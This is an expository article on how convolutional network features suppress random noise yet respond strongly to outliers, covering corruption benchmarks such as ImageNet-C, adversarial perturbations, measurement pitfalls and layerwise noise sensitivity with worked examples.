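# Noise suppression and outlier sensitivity in convolutional network features

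## What features, noise and outliers are in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network processes images and other data arranged in grids. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides small grids of learned weights across the previous layer's output, and it ends with a score for each class it can assign. The intermediate layers compute numbers that represent features, which are properties of the image such as an edge at some angle, a texture or, in deeper layers, part of an object. Training fits the weights, and therefore the features, to a set of labeled images.

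Noise suppression means that random changes in the pixels weaken as they pass through the network to the features. Outlier sensitivity means that the features respond strongly to pixels, image regions or whole images that are far from typical of the training data. One network can have both properties because they concern different inputs.

### From pixels to class scores

Take a grayscale image of four by four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It is black except for a white column on the right:

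$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A toy network classifies an image by whether it shows a vertical or a horizontal edge. It has two filters, or kernels, each a three-by-three grid of weights. The vertical-edge filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The horizontal-edge filter has −1 along its top row, 0 along the middle and 1 along the bottom. These weights are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas a real network learns them.

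**Convolution.** The layer lays a filter over every position where it fits, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For filter $c$, with weights $w$, and input channels $m$ (red, green and blue, or the outputs of an earlier layer), the result at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$z_c(i,j)=\sum_{m}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,m}(u,v)\,x_m(i+u,\,j+v).$$

The grid of numbers that one filter produces in this way is a feature map, and each number in it is the activation of one unit. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give its side length as $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s\rfloor+1$ for an input of side $i$, a filter of side $k$, a border of $p$ added zeros and a step of $s$ pixels between positions. Here that makes $4-3+1=2$, and the two feature maps are

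$$z_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad z_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

(Signal-processing textbooks flip the filter first and call the unflipped version cross-correlation. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, the difference does not matter when the network learns the filter.)

The same step can be written as a matrix multiplication. The image $x$, written as a list of 16 numbers, is multiplied by a matrix $C$ with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the nine filter weights and zeros elsewhere. Convolution is therefore linear, so $C(x+n)=Cx+Cn$ for any noise $n$, and we can calculate the filter's effect on the noise without knowing the image. This is no longer possible once the network applies a nonlinear step.

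**Batch normalization.** Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that rescales each feature map to a standard range:

$$y_c=\gamma_c\,\frac{z_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{v_c+\tau}}+\beta_c .$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $v_c$ are the mean and variance of the map's activations, $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a learned scale and shift, one pair per feature map. During training, the mean and variance are computed from the current batch of images, over all positions in the map. After training they are fixed, so an unusual image does not affect its own normalization, and the step multiplies noise by the same factor as everything else in the map. Measuring noise with the network still in training mode gives a different result, because each activation then also depends on the other images in the batch.

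Suppose that, over the training data, the vertical-edge map has mean 1 and variance 4 and the horizontal-edge map has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ for both. If we ignore $\tau$, the 3s in $z_1$ become 1 and the 0s become −0.5, while $z_2$ stays at zero.

**ReLU.** The rectified linear unit replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)=\max(y,0)$. The −0.5s become 0. Ioffe and Szegedy put normalization before this step, arguing that the distribution of the sums from a convolution is closer to Gaussian than that of the rectified values.

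**Pooling.** A pooling layer slides a window over each feature map and keeps one number per window, either the largest (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling):

$$h_c=\max_{(i,j)\in\text{window}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(y_c(i,j)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad h_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{window}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(y_c(i,j)\big),$$

with $N$ the number of positions in the window. With max pooling over the whole two-by-two map, the toy network arrives at $h=(1,0)$. Average pooling would have given $(0.5,0)$.

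**The linear classifier.** A full-sized network repeats the steps above many times before it reaches its penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, write the activations of that layer as a vector $h(x)$ and the rest of the network as

$$f(x)=W^{\top}h(x)+b,$$

where $W$ holds one weight for every pair of unit and class, and $b$ one constant per class. In the ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, that they train on small images, $h$ has 512 entries. The scores in $f$ are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one: $p_k=e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The largest $p_k$ is the network's confidence. If the toy classifier doubles each entry of $h$, the logits are $(2,0)$ and the answer is "vertical edge" with confidence 0.88. Nothing between the penultimate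 layer and the logits limits a large value, so one activation ten times its usual size moves every logit it feeds by ten times the usual amount.

In the toy network each unit of $h$ stands for one feature, but in general a feature may be either the activation of one unit or a direction across many units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, look for the meaning of a unit by collecting the images that maximize its activation. They do the same for an arbitrary direction $v$ across all the units of a layer by collecting the images that maximize the inner product $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of the layer's activations. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features are directions that are not all at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition.

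### Noise

Noise is random change to an input or an activation that carries no information about the correct answer. Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel its own independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x'_i=x_i+n_i,\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

All the pixels change, about 95 percent of them by less than $2\sigma$. Experimenters usually clip the result to the valid range between 0 and 1, so that near pure black or pure white the noise is no longer quite Gaussian. Impulse noise leaves most pixels alone and drives a random fraction $q$ of them to an extreme:

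$$x'_i=\begin{cases}x_i&\text{with probability }1-q\\0&\text{with probability }q/2\\1&\text{with probability }q/2.\end{cases}$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) associates Gaussian noise with low light and the color version of impulse noise with bit errors. Researchers can also add Gaussian noise to the input of a single layer, scaled to the size of that input. The layer's noise sensitivity is the expected squared relative change in its output.

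The toy network shows how later layers can remove noise. If an impulse turns the third pixel of the top row white, one activation in the vertical-edge map rises from 0 to 1. Normalization takes it to 0, and max pooling discards it in favor of the larger values beside it. In the horizontal-edge map, two activations fall to −1 and ReLU sets them back to 0. The penultimate layer is still $(1,0)$ and the confidence is still 0.88. An impulse of the same size at the third pixel of the bottom row has a different effect. The horizontal-edge filter has positive weights there, so two activations rise to 1. Nothing downstream removes them, and the penultimate layer becomes $(1,1)$. The logits tie and the confidence drops to 0.50.

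### Three kinds of outlier

The literature uses "outlier" to mean at least three things, and a network's response to one is weak evidence of how it will respond to the others.

An *extreme pixel or patch* is a value or a small region far from its usual range inside an otherwise ordinary image. Impulse noise makes extreme pixels, and a sticker or a damaged part of a camera sensor makes an extreme patch. The effect is local at first. With three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, one pixel affects at most 9 activations in each map of the first layer and at most 25 in each map of the second. How far the effect spreads after that depends on depth and pooling.

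A *whole image unlike the training data* may have no extreme pixel. Such an image is usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a source other than the training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), separates two ways in which this happens. Under covariate shift, the images change but the set of classes stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of a dog. Under semantic shift, the classes are new. Detection tests mostly use semantic shift. Sun and colleagues, for example, take their OOD images from sources whose classes do not overlap with the trained ones. Accuracy has no meaning on such images because no trained class is right, but a test can measure whether the network's confidence is low, as it should be. Softmax does not help, because it always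 divides a total of one among the trained classes and has no entry for "none of these".

A *rare training example* does belong to the training set, and to one of its classes, but few other examples resemble it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) places such examples in the "long tail" of the data distribution and gives an informal test for whether an algorithm has memorized one: a model trained with the example predicts its label, and a model trained without it probably would not. Nobody can recognize this sort of outlier from its pixels alone, because it is rare only relative to the rest of the dataset. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, deliberately offer no single definition. They score each example in five ways:

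- the smallest perturbation that changes its class;
- the change in the model's output after further training on data that leave the example out;
- the agreement of an ensemble of models about it;
- the mean confidence of such an ensemble;
- the strength of privacy protection (training with added noise, which prevents a model from memorizing individuals) under which a model still classifies it correctly.

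Where the scores disagree, Carlini and colleagues distinguish memorized exceptions, such as a dress-like garment labeled "shirt", from uncommon submodes, which are small but legitimate varieties of a class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, assumes that a learning algorithm cannot reliably tell truly atypical examples from noise.

Terminology varies enough to cause mistakes. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an outlier as a low-probability member of the distribution of normal data, such as an odd-looking horse among horses, and an anomaly as something from outside that distribution, such as a zebra among the horses. It criticizes the interchangeable use of the two words in other work. Yang and colleagues also distinguish outlier detection, which examines a complete dataset and treats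 the majority as normal, from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which uses a model already fitted to training data to judge new images as they arrive.

### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change to an input, so that the network receives $x+\delta$. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

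The L2 size of a change combines the changes across the whole image, while the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel. In the four-by-four image, altering a single pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both measures. Altering all 16 pixels by 0.125 gives the same L2 size but a quarter of the L-infinity size. With $d$ pixel values, the L2 size can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the L-infinity size, a factor of about 388 for a 224 by 224 color image. Gaussian noise has an L2 size of roughly $\sigma\sqrt d$, which grows with image resolution even if the picture looks no grainier. A reported noise level or attack budget therefore means little without the norm, the pixel range and the image size.

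An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make the network err. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting images, defined the problem as finding the perturbation with the smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ for which the network gives $x+\delta$ a chosen wrong label, while all pixels stay in their valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, usually all those with an L-infinity size of at most $\varepsilon$, and look for the one that maximizes the training loss $L$. They write this as $\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label.

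The standard search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the budget, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and after each step applies a projection $\Pi$ that returns any pixel outside the budget to its edge:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\Big).$$

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack.

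Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift, so they are a kind of OOD input in the broad sense. Adversarial examples and OOD inputs still need different tests. An adversarial image of a cat is still an image of a cat, so the network is wrong if it gives any other answer.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two standards of robustness side by side. Corruption robustness is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over images and over random corruptions $c$, and adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions with the worst perturbation within a budget:

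$$\mathbb E_{c}\Big(\Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big)\qquad\text{against}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p<\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the predicted class. Read literally, the second formula picks one perturbation for all images at once. Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average, so that the adversary chooses afresh for each image, and this stricter version is what PGD tests.

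Even a single filter shows the gap between the two standards. The vertical-edge filter has six weights of size 1. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes its output by an amount with standard deviation $\sqrt6\,\sigma$, about $2.4\sigma$, because the six contributions partly cancel. An adversary who moves the same six pixels by $\sigma$ each, with signs that match the weights, changes the output by $6\sigma$. The two perturbations have about the same L2 norm. For a filter with $n$ weights of equal size, the ratio of the adversarial change to the standard deviation of the noise change is $\sqrt n$, so it grows with the number of inputs.

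A network can thus be stable under typical noise and still fail on rare or chosen inputs. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) credits earlier work with proving that robustness to random noise and vulnerability to attack can coexist. Experiments are needed to determine how well robustness to noise predicts vulnerability to attack in trained networks, and which layers and features account for the difference. These experiments must measure the average and the worst case separately. Random sampling estimates the average with a known margin of error, whereas a search such as PGD shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst input it found.

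## Measuring how well a network classifies noisy images

To measure corruption robustness, a tester adds random noise to images the network has not seen in training and counts how often the network still classifies them correctly. Repeating this at several noise strengths gives a curve of accuracy against noise strength, averaged over the test set. The tester can also measure the noise strength at which the network begins to err on each image, which shows how much this threshold varies between images.

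### Accuracy against noise strength

The tester chooses a type of noise and a list of strengths that starts at zero, then draws $R$ noisy versions of each of $N$ test images at every strength. For Gaussian noise, the accuracy at strength $\sigma$ is

$$A(\sigma)=\frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf 1\big[f(\operatorname{clip}(x_i+\sigma z_{ir}))=y_i\big].$$

Here $z_{ir}$ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise, $f$ is again the predicted class, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For impulse noise, the fraction $q$ of altered pixels replaces $\sigma$.

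An early study shows that the type of noise matters. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) tested AlexNet, VGG19 and GoogLeNet, three convolutional networks widely used at the time, on photographs of 200 bird species. Setting 4 percent of the pixels to black, a change a person hardly notices, lowered accuracy by 20 percent for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 10 percent for VGG19. Gaussian noise in brightness, with a standard deviation of 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, cut AlexNet's accuracy on flower photographs from 87.0 to 43.6 percent.

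Noise strengths should range from zero to the point where the label stops making sense. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that people identified the object better than chance in only 54 of 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the strongest of five noise levels because the object is often no longer visible. Very strong noise also hides differences between networks. In *Deep Feedback Models* (2025), the gap between networks with and without feedback connections was 5.5 percentage points on clean images and 1.8 at the strongest noise. A comparison at one strength can therefore make one network look clearly better than the other or about the same, so results across the full range are needed to see how the gap changes.

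Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, give a sound order of steps for preparing each test image: scale the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits, and then apply the normalization the network expects. Clipping and rounding limit the noisy image to values that an ordinary image file could contain. They also give every network in a comparison the same corrupted images, so that chance differences in the noise do not favor one of them.

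The curve has sampling error. With 10,000 test images, one noise draw per image and an accuracy of 75 percent, the 95 percent interval extends a little under one percentage point either way. More draws per image reduce the error from the noise but not the error from the choice of images.

### The noise level that causes 1 percent errors

An average error of 10 percent can mean that the network always fails on a tenth of the images, or that it fails on every image a tenth of the time. The curve looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, find for each image $x$ the noise level $\sigma_{1\%}$ that satisfies

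$$\Pr_{n\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\sigma_{1\%}^2 I)}\big[f(x+n)\neq y\big]=0.01 .$$

An image that the network misclassifies without noise receives the value 0. Ford and colleagues use this level because, for a linear classifier, it also determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Bisection is a simple way to find the noise strength at which an image's error rate crosses 1 percent. The tester starts with one strength that causes too few errors and one that causes too many, tests the strength halfway between them, and repeats the process on the half that contains the crossing. If the error rate crosses 1 percent more than once as the noise grows, the lowest strength at which it does so is the cautious value to report. Some images may stay below 1 percent even at the strongest noise tested. The tester records their level as "above the maximum", because leaving them out would make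 the network look worse than it is.

Each step of the search estimates a small probability, so the number of draws matters. Suppose the network makes 10 errors in 1,000 draws. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the textbook "plus or minus" when errors are rare, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2R}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{R}+\dfrac{z^2}{4R^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{R}},$$

and with $\hat p=0.01$, $R=1000$ and $z=1.96$ it runs from 0.54 to 1.83 percent. The true error rate could be roughly half or nearly twice the estimate. With 100 errors in 10,000 draws, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. If there are no errors at all in 1,000 draws, the true rate may still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

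The noise level is less uncertain than the error rate. If the boundary between two classes is flat near the image and lies at distance $d$ from it, the error rate is $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function is steep in its tail, so the range from 0.54 to 1.83 percent corresponds to an error of only about 10 percent either way in $\sigma_{1\%}$. For most purposes, 1,000 draws per step are enough.

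The results are best reported as a distribution, for example as the median and quartiles of $\sigma_{1\%}$ with the share of images for which it is zero. Ford and colleagues also measured the error rate on each image for networks trained on noisy images and tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. With $\sigma=0.1$ in both training and testing, about 40 percent of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so the errors were not confined to a few images.

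When sampling every image is too expensive, a gradient can pick out the ones worth sampling. For a class score $s(x)$ and weak Gaussian noise, Rodner and colleagues approximate the variance of the score by

$$\operatorname{Var}[s(x+n)]\approx\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_2^2,$$

which takes one backward pass through the network. The formula predicts how much a score moves, but not whether another class overtakes it, so it cannot replace counting errors. In their bird photographs, the most sensitive images tended to show low-contrast objects, and the network often classified them with high confidence when there was no noise.

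### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Results from separate studies are hard to compare if each uses different noise. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, provides a standard set of corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of the corruptions are types of noise (Gaussian, impulse, and shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons). The others are four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression).

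Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong answers for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Lower scores are better. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 76.7 in 2019.

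A low score may only mean that the network is more accurate on everything. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

The ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell slightly more when images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

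Dividing a network's error rate by AlexNet's gives the same improvement more weight on corruptions that AlexNet handles better. Five fewer errors per hundred images lower the corruption error by 10 points where AlexNet is wrong half the time, but by less than 6 where it is wrong 90 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues object that the scale reflects the peculiarities of one architecture rather than the damage to the image. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error next to the mean corruption error (mCE), which is a simple remedy. Other benchmarks use other reference networks, so their scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C even when they have the same name.

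The mean can also hide a network's weakness to noise. In *From Code to Field* (2025), a test on photographs of diseased mango leaves, Xception had a lower mCE than two ResNets, but its relative corruption error on several kinds of noise was above 130, compared with 100 for the reference network, ResNet-101. It is therefore useful to check the three noise columns separately before the average.

Recent results for convolutional networks can't be ranked together because they use different images, reference networks and training data. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests nine networks on corrupted Tamil handwriting and reports mean corruption error (mCE) relative to the convolutional network VGG16-BN, which is set at 1.00. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the lowest mCE at 0.75, followed by 0.83 for Swin, a transformer (a network that uses attention to relate patches of an image). MnasNet scored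 1.85 despite an accuracy above 97 percent on clean characters. On ImageNet-C, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) raised the accuracy of a small ResNet-18 from 32.9 percent to between 34.2 and 37.6 percent, depending on the random seed. All eight runs improved on the baseline, but the spread between seeds was larger than the smallest gain, so a single training run is not a reliable way to compare methods.

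ImageNet-C has become a less meaningful test for the largest networks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that image collections gathered from the web already contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so networks trained on them have already been exposed to similar distortions. They propose six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as mosaics made of other photographs, though none of the six is pixel noise. ConvNeXt-XXL, the best convolutional network in their results, classified 54.8 percent of these images correctly, against 19.9 percent for a ResNet-50. This comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because ConvNeXt-XXL is much larger and was trained on web images, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

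### Comparison with human vision

In early comparisons, people recognized distorted images far better than networks did. As Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize it, Dodge and Karam (2017) found that people recognized images with Gaussian noise or blur better than convolutional networks, even networks trained on those distortions. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) found that training on one corruption did not carry over to others, and that networks and people made different mistakes.

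Networks have since caught up with people in some tests. Li and colleagues showed 19 people distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 classes. The average participant was right 47.0 percent of the time and the best 55.2 percent, while the best model, a large transformer, reached 67.5 percent. ConvNeXt-XXL roughly matched the best participant overall, doing better on images with overlaid shapes or a checkerboard of brightness changes but worse on the other four distortions.

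*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that people typically remain more accurate than models on an older test set whose 12 distortions include additive noise. That statement is about average accuracy over the whole set, so it does not show whether convolutional networks now match people on noise alone.

Equal accuracy would not mean equal perception in any case. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

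$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If two observers are each right 80 percent of the time, chance alone gives $p_e=0.68$, and agreement on 90 percent of the images gives $\kappa\approx0.69$. Li and colleagues found no values above about 0.45 between models and people. Xu and colleagues likewise found that people agree with one another more than any model agrees with them.

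### Details that change the score

Seemingly minor choices can decide the result, and file format is the clearest example. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. When they applied ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian corruption in memory and passed the pixels directly to the network, it classified 57 percent of the images correctly. The released files contain the same corruption saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, and although people can hardly see the difference, the network's accuracy on them was 10 percent.

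The averages over all five severities show that the loss falls almost entirely on the network trained on noise:

| Training | Test images | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | noise added in memory | 40.3% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary | released JPEG files | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| With Gaussian noise | noise added in memory | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | released JPEG files | 40.3% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

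Noise training appears to add 27 points on Gaussian noise when the noise is added in memory, but fewer than 4 when the noisy images are read from JPEG files. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards fine detail, so the remaining noise is no longer independent from one pixel to the next. The network had apparently adapted more to the statistics of uncompressed Gaussian noise than to noisy pictures in general. Both numbers are valid. The in-memory test isolates the effect of the noise, while the files are closer to what a system receives if its images arrive compressed. A report has to state which test it used, and any table with scores from both must label them. CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version, does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

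Clipping makes the noise weaker than its nominal $\sigma$ and shifts the brightness. On a black pixel, half of all Gaussian draws are negative and clipping removes them. The pixel becomes brighter by $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4\sigma$ on average, and its root-mean-square change drops from $\sigma$ to about $0.7\sigma$. When $\sigma=0.4$, even a mid-gray pixel is clipped to black or white in about a fifth of draws. The same $\sigma$ therefore changes handwritten digits on a black background less than evenly lit photographs, so it helps to report the actual size of the change after clipping. Rounding to 8 bits erases changes smaller than 0.002, so very low values of $\sigma_{1\%}$ need a test without rounding.

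The same $\sigma$ can mean different amounts of noise depending on whether the noise is added before or after the image is normalized and resized. Most ImageNet networks take images normalized by subtracting each color channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ added after normalization therefore equals noise with $\sigma=0.0225$ in the original pixels. Shrinking a noisy image by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Rodner and colleagues avoided this reduction by adding the noise to images already resized for the network.

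Training data can also overlap with the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, ask researchers who do so to disclose it, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise. Excluding the exact test corruptions from training is not enough to make the test noise unfamiliar. The Inception v3 in the table was trained only on Gaussian noise, yet its accuracy on impulse noise applied in memory rose from 38.0 to 66.4 percent. This gain is evidence about pixel noise, not corruption in general, since noise training can make a network worse on other corruptions. Cohen and Gilmore exclude pixel noise from their training augmentation, which makes their noise curves easier to interpret.

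Testing a network on its training images with new noise added does not show how well it classifies noisy images it has never seen. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.15$. It reached 99.9 percent accuracy on training images with noise, but 77.5 percent on test images with the same noise. The gap widened as the noise grew, from 100 and 94.8 percent at $\sigma=0.025$ to 99.4 and 62.2 percent at $\sigma=0.25$. The network had learned to recognize particular training images through the noise, and much of that ability did not transfer to new images.

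## Measuring how noise shrinks or grows from layer to layer

An accuracy curve measures only a network's final output, so two networks can be equally accurate on noisy images but process the noise differently. One may remove most of the noise in its early layers, while the other carries it to the penultimate layer and still answers correctly because its logits are far apart. A tester can distinguish these cases by comparing the activations for a clean input with those for a noisy version of it at every layer.

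### Injecting noise at one layer

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, add the noise inside the network instead of to the image. This isolates what the later layers do to noise from what the earlier ones did. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on an image, with batch normalization fixed at its post-training statistics, and store the activations of every layer.
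2. Choose a layer, call its input $a$, draw a vector $g$ of independent standard normal numbers, and scale it to 10 percent of the length of $a$: $$\eta=0.1\,\|a\|_2\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$
3. Replace $a$ with $a+\eta$, run the remaining layers, and store the new activations $\hat x_j$ of each later layer $j$.
4. Compute the relative error at each of those layers: $$r_j=\frac{\|\hat x_j-x_j\|_2}{\|x_j\|_2}.$$

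Arora and colleagues record $x_j$ before the ReLU. The scaled noise changes each activation by about 10 percent of the layer's root-mean-square activation. Plotting $r_j$ against $j$ gives one curve for each layer that receives noise. Averaging over many images and several noise draws per image gives a stable curve, and the quartiles across images show how much $r_j$ varies.

Their experiment used a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 92.45 percent on validation images. The relative error fell rapidly in the layers above the injection point. The curve shows where noise shrinks, but separate experiments are needed to determine whether convolution, ReLU or pooling is responsible.

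The result depends on where the noise is added, so a report should state this. Noise added after a ReLU makes some activations negative, which the next layer never encountered in training. If the noise is added before the ReLU, the ReLU immediately removes part of it. In a residual network, skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers. If noise is added to only one branch, the other branch contributes a clean copy of the signal when they rejoin, which lowers the relative error even if no layer has filtered out any noise.

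Injected noise also differs from pixel noise that has reached the same depth. Injected Gaussian noise is independent at each position in a feature map, but convolutions make pixel noise correlated between neighboring positions because their filters overlap. A test of how a network handles noisy photographs should therefore include a curve for noise added to the image itself.

### Noise sensitivity and stable rank

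To explain why noise shrinks, Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a map $M$ at an input $x$:

$$\psi(M,x)=\mathbb E_{g\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\left[\frac{\big\|M(x+g\|x\|)-M(x)\big\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right].$$

$M$ can be one layer or several in a row, and all norms are L2 norms unless a subscript indicates otherwise. When $M$ is a matrix, the expectation has an exact value. Linearity reduces the change in the output to $\|x\|\,Mg$. Since the entries of $g$ are independent with variance 1, $\mathbb E[gg^\top]=I$, and therefore

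$$\mathbb E\,\|Mg\|^2=\mathbb E\,\operatorname{tr}(Mgg^\top M^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(MM^\top)=\|M\|_F^2,$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the size of the clean output gives

$$\psi(M,x)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2}\;\ge\;\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

The inequality holds because $\|Mx\|$ is at most $\|M\|_2\|x\|$, where $\|M\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $M$, the greatest factor by which $M$ stretches any vector. The expression on the right is the stable rank. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates, and it equals the number of dimensions when a square matrix stretches all directions equally. It never exceeds the ordinary rank.

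The noise in this definition is very large. Each of the $d$ entries of $x$ receives noise with standard deviation $\|x\|$, so the noise vector is about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the signal. For a matrix this does not matter, because the error scales with the noise. If the noise has a fraction $\lambda$ of the input's length, the root-mean-square relative error of the output is

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\psi(M,x)}{d}} .$$

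A linear layer therefore reduces relative noise when $\psi<d$ and increases it when $\psi>d$. The stable rank limits this reduction. With 512 inputs and a stable rank of 20, noise of 10 percent can shrink to about 2 percent at best.

A matrix with two dimensions shows how much depends on the signal. Let $M=\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$, which stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second unchanged. Its squared Frobenius norm is 101, its largest singular value is 10, and its stable rank is 1.01. With noise of 10 percent of the input's length, the formula gives:

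| Input $x$ | Length of $Mx$ | Noise sensitivity | Relative error of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 10 | 1.01 | 7.1% |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 7.1 | 2 | 10% |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 101 | 71% |

The weights and the noise are the same in all three rows. A signal along the strong direction grows tenfold, while the noise, which is spread over both directions, grows only about sevenfold, so the relative error falls. A signal along the weak direction does not grow, so the same noise nearly drowns it out. A low stable rank therefore makes strong suppression possible but does not guarantee it, because suppression also depends on the signal lying along the strong directions of the weights.

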